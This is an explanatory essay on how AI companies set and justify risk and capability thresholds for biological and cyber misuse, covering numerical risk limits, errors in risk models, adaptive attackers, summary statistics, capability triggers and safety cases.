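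Companies choose their own acceptable level of risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical that they have to set this level in advance, because that stops them from relaxing their standards just before a release.

Stelling and colleagues, at SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and no company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. SaferAI builds quantitative risk models, so its criteria unsurprisingly favor measurable limits, and a low score doesn't show that a company manages risk badly in practice. But the frameworks do leave limits vague. For example, Google DeepMind's biological threshold, which Anterola and colleagues reproduce, refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale" without giving an amount.

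### Classifying a model as a precaution

Anthropic and OpenAI each have two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower ones concern help for people with limited training to make known weapons, and the upper ones mainly concern help for experts to make new and more dangerous ones. Google DeepMind has a single threshold, similar to the lower ones. Anterola and colleagues list how the companies have classified their models:

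| Model | Date | Company's classification |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Lower threshold crossed, as a precaution |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Lower threshold crossed, as a precaution |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Threshold not reached |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Lower threshold crossed; ruling out the upper one "less clear" |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Lower threshold treated as crossed |
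| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Lower threshold crossed; upper one not crossed |

A company may treat a threshold as crossed because it couldn't rule that out. OpenAI, for example, said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 met the threshold, but applied the classification anyway.

This can be a good decision even without a precise estimate. Suppose that missing a real danger would be 20 times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards, and that the safeguards would remove the danger. Adding them is worthwhile if the probability that the model has crossed the threshold exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. The company would therefore make the same decision whether that probability was 20% or 60%.

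This reasoning is harder to apply to the upper threshold. Anthropic did not classify Claude Opus 4.6 as having crossed that threshold, even though it found a crossing harder to rule out. A mistake there would do more harm, so one might expect companies to act on an even smaller probability. Perhaps Anthropic thought a crossing was very unlikely, or that the extra safeguards would be very burdensome, but outsiders can't tell which without numbers.

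A policy also can't trigger anything for a risk it leaves out. GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in two of ten tries. OpenAI classified it as having high cyber capability and introduced safeguards and a programme for trusted users. Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten tries, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. Even without a threshold, a company can restrict a model, but outsiders can't predict from its policy whether it will.

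### What numbers add

A risk threshold defined in words can be read in different ways. Anthropic's upper threshold describes models that give "significant help" towards new weapons. Anterola and colleagues quote the company's April 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.7 as acknowledging that, read literally, this already applied to many models. Anthropic thought the literal reading missed the risk it had in mind, and expected to revise the wording. A numerical limit would also have been hard to check, but its meaning would have been less open to dispute.

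Numerical estimates also let companies compare risks. Koessler and colleagues point out that cyberattacks and biological attacks can both be measured in expected deaths or dollar losses, so a company can check whether it tolerates far more harm from one than from the other. Without estimates, nobody would know if two capability thresholds that both sound serious differed by a factor of 100 in expected deaths.

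Disagreements become easier to see as well. In the Forecasting Research Institute's second survey, the middle half of the estimates for a large human-caused outbreak ranged from 0.005% to 1% a year. Many of those respondents could have agreed that the risk was "low". And a numerical prediction can be wrong in a useful way. After forecasters had greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI in the laboratory trial, many of them lowered their risk estimates. (The annual risk itself gets almost no such feedback.)

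Choosing the limit is a separate problem that depends largely on values. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of other industries in which the acceptable chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. Copying one of these limits would not work well for bioterrorism, because Righetti's estimate of the baseline risk, 0.15% a year for an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths, is already 1,500 times the loosest of them.

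A limit could instead apply to the increase in risk that AI causes. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer this where a risk already exists. They want the increase measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. But no existing method could detect an increase of one in a million on top of a baseline that is uncertain by a factor of 70.

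### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues propose a compromise in which risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. A company or regulator decides how much risk is acceptable, builds a model of how harm could occur, and uses it to find the level of capability at which the risk would become too high. Tests for that level of capability, together with other considerations, then guide the release decision. Exceeding the risk threshold could still have consequences, such as a notice to the board or a regulator, or more tests.

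Righetti's bioterrorism model illustrates how precise this conversion can be at present. With his rounded values, each percentage point that AI adds to science graduates' chance of laboratory success adds about 0.04 percentage points to the annual probability of an epidemic, if nothing else changes. If the limit on added risk were 0.2 percentage points a year, the capability threshold would be a five-point increase in the graduates' chance of success.

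But his range for the share of graduates who would try an attack runs from a tenth of his best guess to ten times it. The capability threshold would be half a percentage point at the top of that range and 50 points at the bottom. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the 95% interval for AI's effect on the core tasks ran from about −10 to +7 points. A similar result for a new model would show that its effect was below 50 points, but not whether it was below five points or half a point.

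The calculation therefore can't place the threshold precisely, but it shows which belief the threshold depends on, so a government with better intelligence about failed plots would know what to correct. Koessler and colleagues would also let a company keep a capability threshold that looks too loose if it has good reasons to distrust the risk estimate. That is sensible while the estimates are this poor, but it also makes it easy for a company to ignore an estimate it finds inconvenient.

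### If the risk model is wrong

A calculated probability assumes that the calculation is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that this assumption can matter more than anything in the calculation when the stated risk is very small. If $X$ is the catastrophe and $A$ means that the argument behind the estimate is sound, then

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

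Suppose a risk model gives a chance of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, and the risk is one in a thousand if it is. The total is

$$0.99 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} + 0.01 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \approx \frac{11}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

Of the total probability of eleven in a million, ten in a million comes from the possibility of error. If the limit were one in 100,000, the model's answer of one in a million would be a tenth of the limit, but the total would be slightly above it.

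A 1% chance of a serious flaw is probably too low for the risk models in this field. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Righetti's main text overstates the rate of plots against US presidents more than 30-fold, and a published formula in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues has a wrong term. If the chance of a serious flaw were 10%, the total in the example would be about one in 10,000.

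Ord and colleagues argue that allowing for error will usually raise an extremely low estimate, because almost any alternative is higher. But an error can also mean the true risk is lower, and they describe a case where this seems to have happened. A particle collider had been running for five years when two researchers found a gap in its safety analysis, which had put the risk of destroying the Earth below two in a billion per year. The researchers' corrected analysis put it below one in a trillion.

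This argument is weaker for larger estimates. Suppose a model's estimate of the annual risk is 1%, but there is a 10% chance that the model is wrong, in which case the risk is 5%. The overall risk is then 1.4%, and the increase is small compared with the existing uncertainty about bioterrorism. The argument is therefore mainly a problem for developers who claim that a risk is negligible.

The weakest part of the method is its estimate of the risk if the argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues admit is very hard to make. Changing that estimate from one in a thousand to one in 100,000 would lower the total in the original example from 11 in a million to 1.1 in a million. Adding a second, independent argument would lower it by about as much, because if each argument had a 1% chance of being flawed, both would be flawed in only one case in 10,000. But independent arguments are hard to find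 when the same few experts and data sets support most of them.

### Attackers adapt and developers choose assumptions

Most of these models treat attackers' choices as fixed probabilities. Suppose that 90% of attackers use a method that works 10% of the time, and the rest use one that works 8% of the time, for an overall success rate of 9.8%. A new safeguard then cuts the success rate of the common method to 1%. The overall rate would fall to 1.7% if attackers kept choosing methods in the same proportions, but only to 8% if they all switched to the other method.

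A National Academies committee raised this kind of objection in 2008 to the US government's bioterrorism risk assessment. Brown and Cox added in 2011 that attackers may know things the defenders' experts don't. For example, experts might judge correctly that one in ten safeguards of a certain type has a hole. Attackers who can test the safeguards in private will attack only those with holes, so every attempt will get through, not the 10% that the experts' estimate would suggest.

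Analysts can assume that attackers always choose the best available route. This gives a more cautious estimate, but it is probably too high for most real attackers, who are often poorly informed and give up. The analyst also has to know which routes exist. Capability thresholds have the same problem, since a developer that tests for one kind of help may miss another that attackers find more useful.

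Developers can adapt too, because a company that wants to release a model has a reason to prefer assumptions that make it look safe, and each assumption can still look reasonable. If a risk estimate multiplies six quantities and the company sets each one 30% below its best guess, the result is about 8.5 times lower than its best guesses would give. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that setting a limit in advance may increase this temptation, even though it prevents the company from deciding afterwards that a high risk was acceptable.

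They suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies use outside assessors and ask different people about different steps of an attack. An assessor who sees only one step has less opportunity to manipulate the total. This would help against deliberate bias, but much less against errors that the assessors share. Someone would also still have to choose the assessors and the scenario. Capability tests involve similar choices, but an outsider can rerun a test more easily than check a guess about how many people want to start an epidemic.

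### The median, the average and the 95th percentile

Even an honest estimate can fall above or below the same limit, depending on which summary statistic people use. Suppose a regulator limited the total risk of the kind of epidemic in Righetti's model to 2% a year. The averages below assume that his results are roughly lognormal.

| Summary of the estimate | Without the AI | With the AI | With the AI, under a 2% limit |
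|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.15% | about 1% | Passes |
| Average | 0.35% | 2.6% | Fails |
| 95th percentile | 1.4% | 13% | Fails |

The average is the right choice if the limit applies to the probability of an epidemic next year. A regulator who wants to be fairly sure that the true rate is below 2% should use the 95th percentile. The median is harder to justify, because an estimate could pass even with a 49% chance that the true rate was above the limit.

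Using an upper percentile makes an AI less likely to pass when the risk estimate is more uncertain. This gives the developer a good reason to do more research, but also a reason to exaggerate confidence in the estimate. If an analyst kept the median at 1% and narrowed the 90% interval to between 0.6% and 1.7% without any new evidence, the AI would pass on all three measures.

The choice of summary matters only when the limit falls among the plausible values. In this example, the result would be a pass at a limit of 20% and a failure at 0.1%, whichever summary is used. For limits between 1% and 13%, the result can depend on the summary, so a regulator would have to specify which one to use before seeing the estimate.

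The scope of the limit needs the same treatment. If each of five companies may add up to one percentage point of annual risk, and each adds 0.5 points, they all comply but together add 2.5 points. A company might also argue that its model adds almost no risk because competitors will soon release similar ones. Koessler and colleagues warn that every company could then behave recklessly on the grounds that the others will. They also describe a regulator changing the scope of a limit carefully. For US rocket launches, the regulator replaced separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which is about the sum of the three.

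### Why there is no common biological threshold

Anterola and colleagues sought a minimum threshold that all companies could share. They proposed one for cyberattacks but could not do so for biology. In their view, none of the three quantities in the expected-harm formula has usable historical data: sophisticated modern attacks are almost unknown, nobody has observed a success rate for the whole process, and the number of deaths is hypothetical. Experts can refine their guesses but cannot check them without data from actual attacks.

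Anterola and colleagues wanted a test that still distinguishes between the best models, that several organisations have validated, and that covers the whole attack. No available test meets all three criteria. Some written biology tests have become too easy, and harder ones cover only part of the attack. Anthropic's trials with experts cover more of it, but other organisations can't repeat them. There is also no shared set of expert estimates of how much AI helps at each stage.

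Righetti's estimate for bioterrorism doesn't contradict their conclusion. One analyst can make a reasonable estimate from his own judgement, but a threshold for the whole industry needs inputs that an auditor could reproduce. If an auditor set the share of people who would attempt an attack at a tenth of Righetti's value, the auditor could not show that either value was wrong.

Anterola and colleagues instead describe a possible future threshold. It would apply when the 90th percentile of the estimated uplift ratio exceeded a preset figure, such as two. With a figure of two, a 10% chance that AI more than doubles an attacker's odds would be enough. The uplift would also have to occur mainly at the stages that hold attackers back, because models already do so well on questions about the early, informational stages that further gains there may add little risk.

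Based on the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, a model could fall above or below a threshold of two depending on which result the rule used. If their combined estimates are roughly lognormal, the 90th percentile of the ratio is slightly above two for a typical task and slightly below two for the core sequence.

A threshold of this kind would also leave out some harm that the California law covers. Anterola and colleagues designed theirs for mass-casualty attacks, whereas the law's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A model that helped people carry out much smaller attacks could stay below the proposed threshold and still pose a catastrophic risk under the law.

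### Bands, capability triggers and safety arguments

A developer could report which order of magnitude a risk falls in instead of a single figure. The European Commission's code allows this, and it seems more honest when estimates are uncertain by a factor of ten or more. But similar estimates can fall in different bands. With bands of 0.1% to 1% and 1% to 10%, Righetti's estimate of 1.05% for the risk with AI falls in the upper band and his reviewers' median of 0.6% falls in the lower one, though the two are practically the same. Bands can also hide large changes, since a rise from 0.11% to 0.9% would stay within the lower band. Giving a probability for each band would solve most of both problems, and would show that Righetti's simulations were split almost evenly between results above and below 1%.

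Capability triggers are easier to check than risk thresholds. Anterola and colleagues propose requiring stronger safeguards once a model can complete the whole simulated network attack within a fixed computing budget. The test doesn't depend on their estimate of $68 billion in added cybercrime, and outsiders could repeat it.

One lucky run could still set off the trigger. Anterola and colleagues propose to prevent this by requiring the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero, but with the method they chose, a single success always meets that condition. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time would set off the trigger in 40% of ten-run tests and 99% of 100-run tests. A company that wanted to avoid setting off the trigger would prefer fewer runs, so the rule has to specify the number of runs, as Anterola and colleagues recommend.

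Such a trigger also does not measure how much harm a model would do. It would treat a model that succeeds once in 100 tries the same as one that succeeds every time, and a model for internal use the same as one with open weights. This is acceptable if the trigger only leads to closer examination, but it would be a crude rule for deciding whether to release a model.

A safety case can combine more evidence. A developer might argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent its misuse, or both, and give evidence for each claim. Company policy has moved in this direction. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic now recommends that developers whose models reach certain capability thresholds provide a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. Anthropic doesn't commit unconditionally to doing this on its own, but it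 does commit to a minimum set of safeguards for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds. The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, also has sections on risk reports and their external review.

In a safety case, a company can use a number where there is good evidence for one and explain the uncertainty elsewhere. But "strong" is no better defined than "significant" or "severe", and a long, well-written argument can be persuasive but wrong. The European code asks companies to state the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold, which at least gives reviewers something to look for.

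Ord and colleagues recommend having one team make the assessment while another tries to show that the danger is real, with the teams criticizing each other's work over several rounds. This would also help with numerical models, but only if the critics have access to the evidence and some influence over the decision. Seven of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero on involving internal auditors.
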